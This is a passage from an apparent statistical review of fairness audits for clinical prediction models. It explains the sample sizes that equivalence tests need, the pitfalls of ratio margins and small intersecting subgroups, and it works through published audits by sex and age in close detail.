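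Several groups have proposed verdicts that allow for unresolved cases. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision-support systems before hospitals use them, has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. *From fairness findings to fairness claims* (Stark and Ritter, 2026) proposes an evidence classification scheme for clinical AI. To use the title's terms, all four audits in the table have the same finding, a gap of 4 points, but only the second has the evidence to claim that the model is equally sensitive in women and men to within 10 points.

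### How many events parity takes

The number of events an equivalence test needs follows from the standard error. Suppose the true sensitivity is p in both sexes, with n events in each, so that the standard error of the gap is √(2p(1 − p)/n). The 90% interval takes up 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed gap. The observed gap will also stray from zero, and it stays within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The margin δ therefore has to cover 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors, which gives

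n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

With p = 0.78 and a margin of 10 points, n is 8.56 × 0.3432/0.01, or about 294 events in each sex. A 5-point margin requires about 1,176 events in each sex, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. At a prevalence of 10%, the two margins require about 2,940 and 11,760 patients of each sex.

The hypothetical audit has 100 events in each sex. At a sensitivity of 78% in both, the confidence interval for the difference extends 9.6 points either side of the estimate, so it fits within the margin only if the model detects the same number of events in women and men. Even if the model's true sensitivity were equal in both sexes, fewer than one in ten such audits would show parity.

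The figure of 294 is optimistic because it applies only if the true gap is zero. If the true sensitivities are 80% and 76%, only 6 points of the 10-point margin remain for chance variation, and the auditor needs about 590 events in each sex. An auditor who cares about only one direction needs fewer, about 212 in each sex if the sensitivities are equal, because a single one-sided test is enough. A one-sided test may suit an audit by age if there is good reason to fear that the model does worse in older patients. It suits an audit by sex less well, because auditors can seldom say beforehand which sex a model will do worse in.

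### The cost of a ratio

Watson and colleagues, most of whom work at the Mayo Clinic, published sample sizes for equivalence tests in October 2026. They use ratios between groups, with a margin of 0.80 to 1.25. Unless they vary one of the settings, a quarter of the patients belong to the smaller group, the prevalence is 25%, and sensitivity and specificity are both 75% in each group. The totals below give 80% power to conclude parity in sensitivity:

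| Setting | Value | Total patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 30,700 |
| | 10% | 3,100 |
| | 25% | 1,200 |
| | 50% | 600 |
| Share of patients in the smaller group | 10% | 2,600 |
| | 25% | 1,200 |
| | 50% | 900 |

Multiplying each total sample size by its prevalence gives roughly 300 events, so the number of events required hardly changes with prevalence. The totals differ because an auditor must collect many more patients to find that many events when the outcome is rare.

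The total number of patients needed also depends heavily on which measure the audit compares. Under the default settings, showing parity takes 1,230 patients for sensitivity, 11,067 for the false negative rate and 19,672 for the odds ratio, although all three describe the same flagged and missed cases. The totals differ because the limits of 0.80 to 1.25 leave a window 34 percentage points wide for sensitivity, 11 for the false negative rate and 8 for the odds ratio.

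The invented model shows what an auditor can do with this, whether by design or by accident:

| Comparison of men with women | Estimate | 90% interval | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in sensitivity | 4 points lower | 13.6 lower to 5.6 higher | 10 points | Inconclusive |
| Ratio of sensitivities | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.08 | 0.80 to 1.25 | Parity |
| Ratio of false negative rates | 1.20 | 0.77 to 1.86 | 0.80 to 1.25 | Inconclusive |
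| Odds ratio | 0.79 | 0.45 to 1.39 | 0.80 to 1.25 | Inconclusive |

One of the four rows is a formally correct equivalence test that concludes there is parity. It can do so with 100 events in each sex because four-fifths of 80% is 64%, so the margin allows a 16-point shortfall in men. An equivalence test guards against mistaking noise for parity, but it does not correct a margin that is too generous. With the stricter nineteen-twentieths ratio, the auditor needs about 340 cancers in each group if sensitivity is 95%, and about 1,840 events if it is 78%.

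The same cohort can be large enough to show parity on some measures but not on others. One of Watson and colleagues' examples is a model of colorectal cancer recurrence, whose developers compared its performance in 1,981 non-White and 2,249 White patients. The comparison was by race, but the same calculations would apply to sex. About 11% of the patients had a recurrence. The model flagged about 72% of the patients, with a sensitivity of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 69.9%. The cohort gave high power to show parity in sensitivity, specificity, the false positive rate and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome). Power was limited for positive predictive value and essentially absent for the false negative rate.

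That last result is based on few missed cases. About 474 of the 4,230 patients had a recurrence, and the model missed about 7% of them, so the audit compares about 16 missed cases in one group with about 18 in the other. Even if the two observed false negative rates were equal, the 90% interval for their ratio would run from about 0.58 to 1.72.

In Watson and colleagues' other example, a model detects a lung cancer mutation from pathology slides. Of the 1,465 patients, 6.1% (about 89) had Asian ancestry and the rest European. The calculation assumes that 25% of each group has the mutation, which gives about 22 patients with it in the smaller group. Watson and colleagues found high power for specificity and both predictive values, and little or no power for the other measures. The high-power results are somewhat doubtful too, because they recommend at least five patients in every relevant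 cell of the table for their approximation to hold, and with a specificity of 99% the smaller group would have fewer than one false positive.

Under the default settings, positive predictive value needs larger samples than sensitivity does: 5,100 patients when the smaller group makes up 10% of the sample, 2,500 at 25% and 1,800 at 50%. Because positive predictive value depends on prevalence, power can also fall when prevalence differs between groups. With 2,450 patients, power is 80% if prevalence is 25% in both groups, but 41% if it is 25% in one and 30% in the other, with sensitivity and specificity still equal. Prevalence differs by much more than five percentage points between most age bands.

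### Planning the sample, and who has to prove what

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula for the total number of patients, n:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( σ₁²/s + σ₂²/(1 − s) ) / (τ − T)²

Here s is the share of patients in the first group, T is the tolerance and τ is the larger gap the auditor suspects. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. The test is one-sided, so 1.645 would be enough, and using 1.96 overstates the number of patients needed. The σ² terms are the variance that one patient contributes in each group. For sensitivity this is p(1 − p) divided by the prevalence, because only patients with the event count. The auditor has to guess these variances from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study.

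The same reasoning gives the variance for the predictive values. If the model flags a share f of the n patients in a group, positive predictive value (PPV) is a proportion among n × f people. Its squared standard error is therefore PPV(1 − PPV)/(n × f), and its variance per patient is PPV(1 − PPV)/f. Negative predictive value (NPV) is a proportion among the unflagged patients, so its variance per patient is NPV(1 − NPV)/(1 − f). In the invented example, a false positive rate of 15% in each sex means the model flags 215 women and 211 men, with PPVs of 37% and 36%. The gap of about 1 point has a 95% interval of about 9 points either way.

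Singh and colleagues also show that the total sample is smallest when each group's share is proportional to its σ. Two sexes with similar prevalence should therefore be about equal in number, but the best shares for age bands can be very unequal. Suppose the outcome occurs in 2% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and the model's sensitivity is 78% in both. An equivalence test with a 10-point margin needs about 16,200 patients if half come from each band, but about 12,700 if 76% come from the younger band. Sampling consecutive hospital patients usually produces the opposite mix, with too many older patients and only a handful of events among the young.

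The formula is for a test whose null hypothesis is that the gap is no larger than the tolerance, so rejecting the null means declaring the model unfair. Singh and colleagues think this suits an external auditor, who needs strong evidence before accusing a developer. An internal auditor who wants to conclude that the model is fair might prefer to swap the two hypotheses, which gives the parity test described above.

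With the 100 events per sex in the invented example, the external auditor cannot show that the gap exceeds 10 points, and the internal auditor cannot show that it does not. A developer might run the external auditor's test, fail to reject its null hypothesis and publish this as evidence of fairness. That would be a mistake, because the test assumes the gap is no more than 10 points unless the data show otherwise. For patients, declaring an unfair model fair means it enters clinics with a reassuring label, while declaring a fair model unfair delays a useful tool.

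### Ranking and calibration need samples of their own

These formulas cover measures that are proportions. Watson and colleagues leave AUC and calibration for future work, partly because it is unclear what margin for a difference in AUC a clinician could interpret. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) give better guidance, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, on how many patients a validation study needs as a whole. They consider the old rule of thumb of at least 100 events and 100 non-events only a starting point, because precision also depends on things like how widely the predicted risks are spread.

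In one example, a model predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which happened to 43% of them. Estimating the AUC with a 95% interval 0.1 wide requires 347 participants. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide requires 949, of whom 408 deteriorate. An audit by sex would need that many women and that many men to reach the same precision in each group. The estimated gap between the sexes would still be less precise than either group's estimate, since two AUCs with intervals 0.1 wide give a difference with an interval about 0.14 wide.

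If the invented model has an AUC of 0.80 in both sexes and the audit includes 1,000 patients and 100 events in each, the standard error that Riley and colleagues recommend gives the AUC gap a 95% interval of about ±0.065. The auditor would need about ten times as many patients to conclude parity within a margin of 0.03, the tolerance in the intensive-care audit.

Calibration is even harder to audit. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of the covid-19 model, each with 100 participants and about 43 events, and assumed that every predicted risk was correct. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed frequency ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across studies. An auditor who compared one such calibration curve for women with another for men could therefore find a large gap even though the model was perfectly calibrated for everyone. With 949 participants, the curves differed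 by about 0.05 to 0.15 over most of the range.

### Many groups and small cells

Adding age to an audit by sex can easily raise the number of groups from two to eight. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built an audit benchmark from synthetic patients, with 12,000 in each disease cohort. They divided the patients by sex, age, race, income and other characteristics, which produced 78 cells. The median cell held 308 test patients, 54 of the 78 held fewer than 500, and the smallest held 30. The outcomes were common, with prevalences from 17% to 38%, so a cell of 308 patients would contain roughly 50 to 120 events. At a prevalence of 10%, it would contain about 31, and the confidence interval for the gap in sensitivity between two such cells would extend about 20 percentage points either way.

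Chance gaps grow as cells multiply, even when the model treats everyone alike. Suppose the invented model has a true sensitivity of 78% in every patient group, and the auditor divides the same 200 events in different ways. The gap between the best and the worst cell will on average be as follows:

| Division | Cells | Events per cell | Average largest gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | 2 | 100 | 4.7 points |
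| By four age bands | 4 | 50 | 12 points |
| By sex and age band | 8 | 25 | 24 points |

The observed 4-point gap between the sexes is therefore slightly smaller than the gap expected by chance from a model that performs equally well for both. With four age bands, a model that performs equally well in all of them would exceed the 10-point tolerance more than half the time. The table assumes that every cell has the same number of events, but the youngest bands usually have the fewest, which makes the largest gap expected by chance bigger.

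The largest gap among many cells is likely to be exaggerated, and a small cell that performs worst in one test set will often do better in the next. Testing many pairs of cells also produces false alarms. Eight cells make 28 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level gives an average of 1.4 false alarms when no real gaps exist. The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by setting a stricter standard. With eight tests, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. The stricter standard also reduces power, including in cells where power was already low.

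Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, offer software for audits of this kind. To limit the number of tests, it compares each cell with the patients who differ from it on every characteristic. For instance, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. Eight cells then need only eight tests, but each comparison mixes sex with age and leaves out patients, such as young men and older women, who could help to separate the two. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because a chance gap then looks like a confirmed suspicion. The software lets the auditor exclude cells below a chosen size, and it uses interval methods that still work when cells are small. For example, if a model catches all 25 events in a cell, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the sensitivity were certain to be 100%. The software instead uses the Wilson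 interval for such proportions, which here runs from 87% to 100%.

A claim of parity needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because an auditor who wants to say that the model is equally sensitive in all eight cells must pass every equivalence test. This requirement lowers the overall power. If each of the eight comparisons had 80% power and they were independent, a model with equal sensitivity in every cell would pass all of them only 17% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all eight, each comparison would need about 97% power.

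Because age is a number, an auditor can test for error differences without cutting it into bands. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) sorts patients by age, subtracts the average prediction error from each patient's error, and keeps a running total of the results. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model predicts too low for older patients, the total drifts away from zero and turns at the age where the errors change. The test compares the total's furthest distance from zero, suitably scaled, with a single critical value, 1.358 at the 5% level. This avoids testing every possible age cut-off separately, which would produce many false alarms. *FairTree* then repeats the procedure on the squared errors to look for ages at which predictions are more scattered without being too high or too low on average. As with any test for differences, a non-significant result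 in a small sample does not show that the errors are unrelated to age.

An audit can also handle small cells by borrowing information from similar patients. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, fit a second statistical model that uses sex, age and other characteristics to estimate the scores that the prediction model gives to patients with and without the outcome. The estimate for older women then draws on scores from younger women and older men. They tested this on simulated patients and on 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. For the admissions, they drew samples of 5,000 and treated the full dataset as the truth. Their estimates were generally closer to the truth than estimates from each cell alone, and the gains were greatest in the smallest cells.

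Borrowing data from other groups carries serious risks for an audit. When the simulated scores depended on combinations of characteristics and the second model did not allow for this, its AUC estimates had much larger errors than the plain ones, even in some of the larger groups. Miller and colleagues therefore check how well the second model fits each cell, and use the plain estimate where it fits badly. Their intervals were also slightly too narrow. Because every estimate uses data from the other groups, the estimates are correlated, which they say can complicate measuring the disparity between groups. Herlihy and colleagues proposed a structured regression for small intersecting groups in 2024, and Ferrara and colleagues proposed tests that adapt to group size in 2025. A method that estimates performance in older women partly from data on older men will tend to pull the two estimates together.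 If a prediction model performs poorly in older women in particular, this can hide the problem, and a cell with 25 events has too little data of its own to reveal it.

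## Small single-study audits read closely

Papers usually report an audit by sex or age in one table and a one-sentence conclusion. To check the conclusion, readers have to find the counts elsewhere in the paper or calculate them from the published rates. Five audits from 2025 and 2026 give enough detail to do this. Four compare groups within cohorts of at most a few hundred people. The fifth has nearly a million patients, which solves some problems but not others.

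### Errors in a predicted quantity

Yang, Huang and Shi (2026), in *Digital health interventions from the humanistic perspective of sports*, present a deep-learning model for personalised exercise advice. It predicts how many calories a person burns in a workout, so it is not a clinical prediction model, but clinical papers use the same plus-minus notation for their results. Its mean absolute error was 13.12 ± 0.34 calories in men and 13.23 ± 0.38 in women, and 12.97 ± 0.29 in people under 40 and 13.36 ± 0.40 in older people. They conclude that the model has no systematic bias in favour of any subgroup. In their main results, the plus-minus figure is the standard deviation over ten training runs with different random seeds, and the subgroup figures appear to be calculated the same way. This spread mainly shows how much the result depends on the random seed, whereas a claim about men and women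 in general needs the spread over patients.

We can approximate that spread by assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve, which makes the standard deviation of the absolute errors about 0.76 times their mean. The 95% interval for the gap between two groups of n people then extends about 2.1/√n times the mean absolute error either way. The exercise model had 450 people in its test set, so with 225 of each sex the interval extends 14% of the mean absolute error, or 1.8 calories, either way. With 60 of each sex it would extend 27%. An audit of a predicted quantity can use fewer people than an audit of sensitivity, because everyone in the test set contributes to the mean absolute error, while only people with the condition contribute to sensitivity.

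*Leveraging machine learning for digital gait analysis in ataxia* (Wegner, Grobe-Einsler and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports no relevant difference in a clinical model's error between men and women. Ataxias are diseases that impair balance and coordination, and neurologists score the patient's walk from 0 (normal) to 8 (unable to walk). The researchers filmed 91 patients and 28 healthy people, extracted joint positions from the video, and trained models to reproduce the neurologist's score. The root mean square error, which squares errors before averaging and so gives large ones more weight, was 0.634 in 59 men and 0.751 in 60 women.

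The women's error is 18% higher. If the errors follow a bell curve and each person counts once, the 95% interval for the ratio of women's error to men's runs from about 0.92 to 1.53, so the model could be slightly more accurate in women, or its typical error could be about 50% larger in women than in men. Whether the gap matters depends on the use. Wegner and colleagues hope that such scores will help to monitor treatment, and a noisier score in women would make the same treatment effect harder to see in them.

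Some researchers claim equal performance on the basis of a p-value alone. *Machine learning based, subject-specific, gender and race independent, non-invasive estimation of the arterial blood pressure* tested whether absolute errors differed by sex and reported p-values of 0.27 for systolic and 0.09 for diastolic pressure. It concluded that the model performed equally well in both sexes, although the diastolic result, if anything, suggests a difference.

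*Camera-based HbA1c estimation using remote photoplethysmography* reports the size and uncertainty of a sex gap in error, which a p-value alone does not give. The model estimates HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar over recent months, from a camera's view of the skin. In one cohort, its mean absolute error was 1.30 percentage points in 59 men and 1.70 in 47 women. A baseline that predicts the same average value for everyone had an error of 1.27 in men and 1.34 in women. The model's error therefore exceeded the baseline's by 0.32 points more in women than in men, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.65. A second cohort showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The researchers call the differences not statistically significant and the analysis exploratory, and they do not claim that the model is equally accurate for men and women.

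The baseline is useful because some patients are harder to predict for any model. In the second cohort, the model's error was 2.13 points in the youngest third of participants and 1.15 in the oldest third. The baseline's errors were 1.84 and 1.11, so most of the age gap came from greater variation in HbA1c among the younger participants. The model also did worse than the baseline overall in both cohorts, which a comparison between men and women would not have shown.

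Readers can also quickly check an audit's averages, because the average error over all patients must lie between the averages for men and women. *Eigen-guided transformer* (Saeed and Aldera, 2026) forecasts creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and reports errors of 0.0832 in 298 men and 0.0838 in 399 women, which it calls equitable. But its overall error is 0.132, so the overall and subgroup figures cannot come from the same calculation on the same patients, and readers do not know what the subgroup figures measure. The exercise model has the same problem to a lesser degree, with an overall error of 13.24.

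### A p-value above 0.05 read as fairness

Cerebral venous thrombosis is a clot in the veins that drain the brain. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 3-month prognosis of cerebral venous thrombosis*, used five blood markers of inflammation to predict which patients would still have some disability three months after leaving hospital. They developed the model on 350 patients, 112 of whom had this poor outcome. They then tested it on 152 patients from another hospital (61 women and 91 men), 46 of whom had a poor outcome.

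To check fairness, they fitted a regression of the outcome on the predicted risk, age, sex, treatments, and the product of the predicted risk with each of these. The product terms, called interactions, test whether a rise in predicted risk means the same rise in actual risk for different patients. The interaction p-values were 0.420 for sex and 0.223 for age. They concluded that the model's performance is "consistent and unbiased" across demographic groups, though in the abstract they more cautiously describe the analyses as exploratory.

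An interaction test can miss a constant error in one sex's predictions. If a model overestimated every woman's risk by about 10 points, a given rise in predicted risk would still correspond to the same rise in actual risk for both sexes, and the interaction would be close to zero. The term for sex would show the error, and its p-value in the same regression is 0.042. Taken at face value, this means women and men with the same predicted risk had different outcomes. Huang and colleagues mention a possible biological or healthcare difference, but a biased model would also produce this result.

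The regression is hard to trust, though. The paper describes it as logistic, and in a logistic regression the standard error of a yes-or-no term such as sex cannot be smaller than 4/√n. For 350 patients that minimum is about 0.21, but the published standard error is 0.0141. P-values based on standard errors that small mean little, whether they fall above or below 0.05.

The second hospital's subgroup results have a similar problem. Sensitivity was 0.75 in men and 0.73 in women, with a reported interval of 0.65 to 0.81 for women. An interval that narrow needs about 120 women with a poor outcome, but the cohort had only 61 women. If 30% of them had a poor outcome, as in the whole cohort, that is about 18 women, which gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.94. The interval for the 2-point gap between the sexes is then roughly −24 to +28 points.

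The age comparison is even less precise. Sensitivity was 0.76 in patients under 50 and 0.72 in those 50 or over. At most a quarter of the patients were older than 47.5, so no more than 38 were 50 or over, and perhaps 11 of those had a poor outcome. The interval for the 4-point gap extends about 30 points either way.

If the true sensitivity were 80% in men and 60% in women, a significance test on a cohort like this one would miss the gap about seven times in ten. The model may well be fair, but the audit would probably have found no significant gap even if it were not.

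### Equal ranking, unequal sensitivity

*Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* (Hwang, Son and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 physically active young adults with chronic ankle instability for two years. Twenty-eight of the 49 men and 13 of the 47 women injured the ankle again. The main model is a form of logistic regression with 14 predictors, including previous sprains, ankle flexibility, balance and sex. It ranked patients about equally well within each sex, with an AUC of 0.775 in women and 0.767 in men.

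The researchers then set one threshold for everyone, chosen to maximise sensitivity plus specificity. At that threshold the model flagged 8 of the 13 women who were reinjured (0.615) and 26 of the 28 men who were (0.929). It also flagged 8 of the 34 women and 13 of the 21 men who were not reinjured. Sensitivity therefore differed by 31 percentage points and the false positive rate by 38. The equalized odds difference is the larger of these two gaps, 0.384.

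An AUC calculated within each sex compares women with women and men with men, so it cannot detect that one sex's predicted risks are all higher than the other's. That difference affects who is flagged when both sexes share one threshold. For example, the scores of people who were and were not reinjured might form two bell curves within each sex, with centres 1.05 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then 0.77 in each sex. Moving both of the men's curves up by 1.1 standard deviations leaves the two AUCs unchanged, but a threshold that catches 62% of the women's reinjuries now catches 92% of the men's. It also flags 22% of the women and 63% of the men who are not reinjured. These curves are invented, but their results are very close to the study's.

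The model gave men higher scores because 57% of the men were reinjured, compared with 28% of the women, and sex was its strongest predictor. A model that estimates risk correctly should do this in such a cohort. It is less clear that the difference holds elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues cite a higher rate of ankle sprains in female athletes than in male athletes generally, and their estimate of the men's excess odds of reinjury has an interval from 1.4 to 9.0.

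The evidence that the AUCs are equal is also weak. With so few events, the 95% interval for the gap of 0.008 extends about 0.21 either way, so the model could rank patients by risk much more accurately among women than among men, or much less accurately.

### A separate threshold for each sex

Hwang and colleagues tried a remedy that leaves the model alone and gives each sex its own threshold, estimated from the training patients of that sex. The equalized odds difference fell from 0.384 to 0.164, a reduction of 57%. They do not give the new numbers of flagged patients in the main text, but their ratios fit only one set of whole patients:

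| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Reinjured women flagged | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Reinjured men flagged | 26 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Uninjured women flagged | 8 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Uninjured men flagged | 13 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Reinjuries missed, both sexes | 7 | 11 |
| False alarms, both sexes | 21 | 18 |

Most of the improvement in parity came from changes in the men's predictions. The model caught two more reinjuries in women, with one more false alarm, but missed six more in men, with four fewer false alarms. This trade benefits the men only if a false alarm does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a missed reinjury. If a flag leads to balance training and ankle exercises, as the researchers suggest, a false alarm takes some of a patient's time, and the trade looks bad. They write that thresholds can reduce the disparity "without sacrificing overall predictive performance".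 This is true of the AUC, but overall sensitivity fell from 83% to 73%.

Separate thresholds also mean that a man and a woman with the same predicted risk can get different advice. If the risks are accurate for both sexes, some women will get the exercises while some men at higher risk will not. A clinic that wanted to catch more of the women's reinjuries could instead lower the threshold for everyone. This would not reduce the men's sensitivity, but it would cause more false alarms.

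The size of the improvement is very uncertain. Bootstrap intervals, from resampling the 96 participants, run from 0.210 to 0.670 before the change and from 0.044 to 0.431 after it. The lower end of 0.044 does not prove that a gap remains, because an equalized odds difference cannot be negative. With these numbers of patients, a model with equal error rates in both sexes would show a difference of about 0.16 on average by chance. The remedied model's 0.164 is therefore typical of a model with equal error rates, but a true gap of 0.4 would also fit the interval.

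The thresholds are unreliable, since the women's was estimated from only about ten reinjured women in each round. The remedy's effect also varied across the study's other algorithms. For one of them, the equalized odds difference fell by 44%, from 0.242 to 0.135. For another it fell by only 13%, from 0.234 to 0.203, although the model now flagged women and men at almost exactly the same rate (a ratio of 1.001). That model would have passed an audit that applied the four-fifths rule to flag rates, despite a 20-point gap in errors.

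To their credit, Hwang and colleagues give readers the information needed to reach these conclusions. They report intervals for every fairness measure, warn that a single woman changes sensitivity by 7.7 points, and say in the abstract that the main model's flag-rate ratio, 0.683, is below 0.80. That last caveat may be too harsh, because a model without any errors would have a ratio of 0.48 given the reinjury rates in this cohort. However, "Sex-Equitable" in the title is a stronger claim than the results justify.

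### Nearly a million patients and a lenient band

*The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* (Nanevski, Jäger and colleagues, 2025), which predicts falls among patients at two hospitals in Germany, allows a firmer comparison of the sexes because its numbers are large. The university hospital had 931,726 patients, of whom 10,442 fell, and the geriatric hospital had 12,773, of whom 1,728 fell. The researchers accepted a ratio between groups from 0.80 to 1.25, a range derived from the four-fifths rule. They applied it to the false negative rate and to the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged patients who do not fall.

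| Ratio, men to women | Geriatric hospital | University hospital |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.870 (0.687 to 0.980) | 0.957 (0.937 to 0.983) |
| False discovery rate | 0.912 (0.858 to 0.981) | 1.005 (0.969 to 1.038) |

All four ratios pass, and according to the abstract, the analysis "ruled out disparities" between the sexes. The ranges in brackets show the spread over five rounds of cross-validation, each testing on a different fifth of the patients. With five values, each range runs practically from the smallest to the largest. The range for the geriatric hospital's false negative rate extends well below 0.80.

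The data are better than this range suggests. The geriatric hospital had 866 women and 862 men who fell. If the model missed at least half of them, a 90% interval over all these patients would run from about 0.80 to 0.94 or be narrower, which just about fits the band. It would also exclude 1, so the model probably missed women's falls somewhat more often than men's, though the disparity is small enough to accept as parity within the band. The university hospital's ratios for sex come from thousands of falls and are the strongest evidence of parity in these five audits.

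Nanevski and colleagues chose these two rates because positive predictive value is often low when an outcome is rare, and ratios of small numbers are unstable. The false discovery rate is one minus positive predictive value, so it is larger and its ratios are steadier. But these ratios can hide large differences, as ratios of high sensitivities can. False discovery rates of 80% and 95% have a ratio of 1.19 and pass, although one in five flags is correct in the first group and one in twenty in the second.

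The audit by age is much less solid. In the geriatric hospital, only 12 patients were 100 or older, and 3 of them fell. This age group failed on the false negative rate, with a ratio of 1.593 to patients aged 80 to 90 and a narrow range of 1.482 to 1.699. Three fallers cannot give a precise estimate, but the range could be that narrow if the model missed all three, because only the rate in the comparison group would then vary. If so, the model missed about 63% of the patients aged 80 to 90 who fell, and under the accepted range of 0.80 to 1.25, any group would pass if the model missed between 50% and 78% of its fallers.

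In the university hospital, Nanevski and colleagues compared every age band with patients aged 30 to 40, the largest band. All bands from 40 upwards failed on the false discovery rate, mostly with ratios around 1.4. Patients aged 80 to 90 had the most falls, 3,061 against 316 in the 30 to 40 band. If they were the reference group, all bands from 40 to 110 would pass and those below 40 would fail. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of age bands and reference group. The ranges are also wide and include 1 for every band between 40 and 110, so the failures are as uncertain as many of the passes.

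They also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired values by ranking their differences, and found no significant difference between any two groups. If the pairs were the five rounds of cross-validation, as in the rest of the analysis, the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give is 0.0625, so it could not have shown a significant difference at the 5% level even if the model had done worse for one group in every round. The researchers acknowledge that the sample for this test may have been too small.

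### One impaired man

For *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline* (2026), Moshfeghi, Ghoreishi and colleagues put sensors in the cars of 51 Florida drivers aged 65 and over to see whether they could detect mild cognitive impairment from driving patterns. Nine women and one man had the condition. The model used sex as one of its 11 predictors and had an AUC of 0.698, with an interval from 0.493 to 0.872.

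Among men the AUC was 0.000, because the model gave the one impaired man a lower risk than all 27 unimpaired men. Sensitivity in men was 0%, and with one case the only other possible value was 100%. Among women the model flagged 8 of the 9 impaired drivers but also 12 of the 14 unimpaired ones, and its AUC was 0.429, slightly worse than chance. In the audit by age, the 65 to 72 band had no impaired drivers.

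The abstract attributes these disparities to "cohort composition rather than systematic model bias". The cohort is probably the cause, because nearly all the impaired drivers were women and the model learned to treat being a woman as a sign of impairment. But an unbalanced sample is a common source of model bias, and in the results section the same researchers write that the model systematically underestimates risk in men. The cause also doesn't change the effect on an unimpaired woman whom the model flags.

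The audit does give useful information about false positive rates, which were 86% in women and 7% in men. The gap is 78 points, with an interval from about 57 to 99. The rates come from 14 women and 27 men, which is enough to detect a gap that large.

The sensitivity gap, by contrast, depends on one man, the only one among the 10 impaired drivers. When Moshfeghi and colleagues refitted the model without age, sex and other personal data, the gap in false positive rates shrank to 9 points. The gap in false negative rates was still 67 points, which they attributed to the man, whom the model "still missed". Their other figures contradict this. The refitted model caught 4 of the 10 impaired drivers. If it had missed the man, it would have caught 4 of the 9 women, and the gap would be 44 points. The gap is 67 points only if it caught the man and 3 of the 9 women. The sensitivity gap therefore went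 from 89 points in the women's favour to 67 points in the man's.

The researchers present their study as a pilot and want at least 50 impaired drivers, balanced by sex, before anyone relies on the model. That would be far better, but with 25 cases of each sex, a significance test would still reach 80% power only for sensitivity gaps of about 34 percentage points or more.

### Which designs could have found a harmful gap

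The same calculation for the other audits separates those that could have failed an unfair model from those that could not. It assumes a sensitivity of about 75% in both sexes and a conventional test at the 5% level:

| Audit | Events in women and men | Gap in sensitivity the test would find 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, university hospital | 4,696 and 5,746 | 2 to 3 points |
| Falls, geriatric hospital | 866 and 862 | 6 points |
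| Cerebral venous thrombosis, second hospital | about 18 and 28 | 37 points |
| Ankle reinjury | 13 and 28 | 41 points |
| Cognitive impairment in drivers | 9 and 1 | none, however large |

Only the fall-risk model's pass on sex is very informative, because a model that did clearly worse in women would probably have failed that test. The thrombosis model's pass on sensitivity provides almost no evidence about fairness. The ankle study found a gap at one threshold mainly because the gap was very large. For the ataxia model, women's error would have to be about 44% higher than men's for a test to have the same chance of finding the gap.

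*Establishment and validation of an electrocardiogram vector-based machine learning model* describes a model that converts heart tracings from patients lying face down into standard ones. The paper reports that diagnostic accuracy "was maintained across subgroups", with moderate variations. The AUC was 0.875 in men and 0.704 in women, but the women's interval, from 0.455 to 0.914, includes both a useless model and an excellent one, so the result can't show whether the model works as well in women as in men.

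Large groups also let an auditor examine sex and age together. *Early prediction of post-dialysis systolic and diastolic blood pressure using intradialytic data*, a study of kidney patients in Senegal, reports errors for 20 combinations of sex, age and weight. Among middle-aged people of normal weight, the mean absolute error for systolic pressure was 17.07 mmHg in women (612 observations) and 10.81 in men (423). If the observations are independent, the interval around this 6.3 mmHg gap is only about 1.3 either way. Repeated dialysis sessions from the same patients would widen the interval, but probably not enough for it to include zero.

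## Large cohorts and tests at other hospitals

Of the audits examined in detail above, only the fall-risk study at the university hospital had thousands of events in each sex. With larger cohorts, we can be more confident that a gap is real, but we may still not know what causes it or whether the same model would show it at another hospital.

### Two heart scores in three datasets

Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022) tested two established formulas in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*. CHARGE-AF estimates the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that makes strokes more likely. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and doctors following US guidelines use them to decide whom to consider for cholesterol-lowering drugs.

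The three datasets were Explorys, which pools records from several US health systems (21.8 million people), Mass General Brigham, a New England hospital network (521,000), and UK Biobank (503,000). The researchers left out anyone without the data needed to calculate a score and, in the two American datasets, anyone without regular outpatient visits. For atrial fibrillation, this left 4.75 million people in Explorys (196,252 of whom developed it), 175,000 in Mass General Brigham (7,877) and 445,000 in UK Biobank (7,404).

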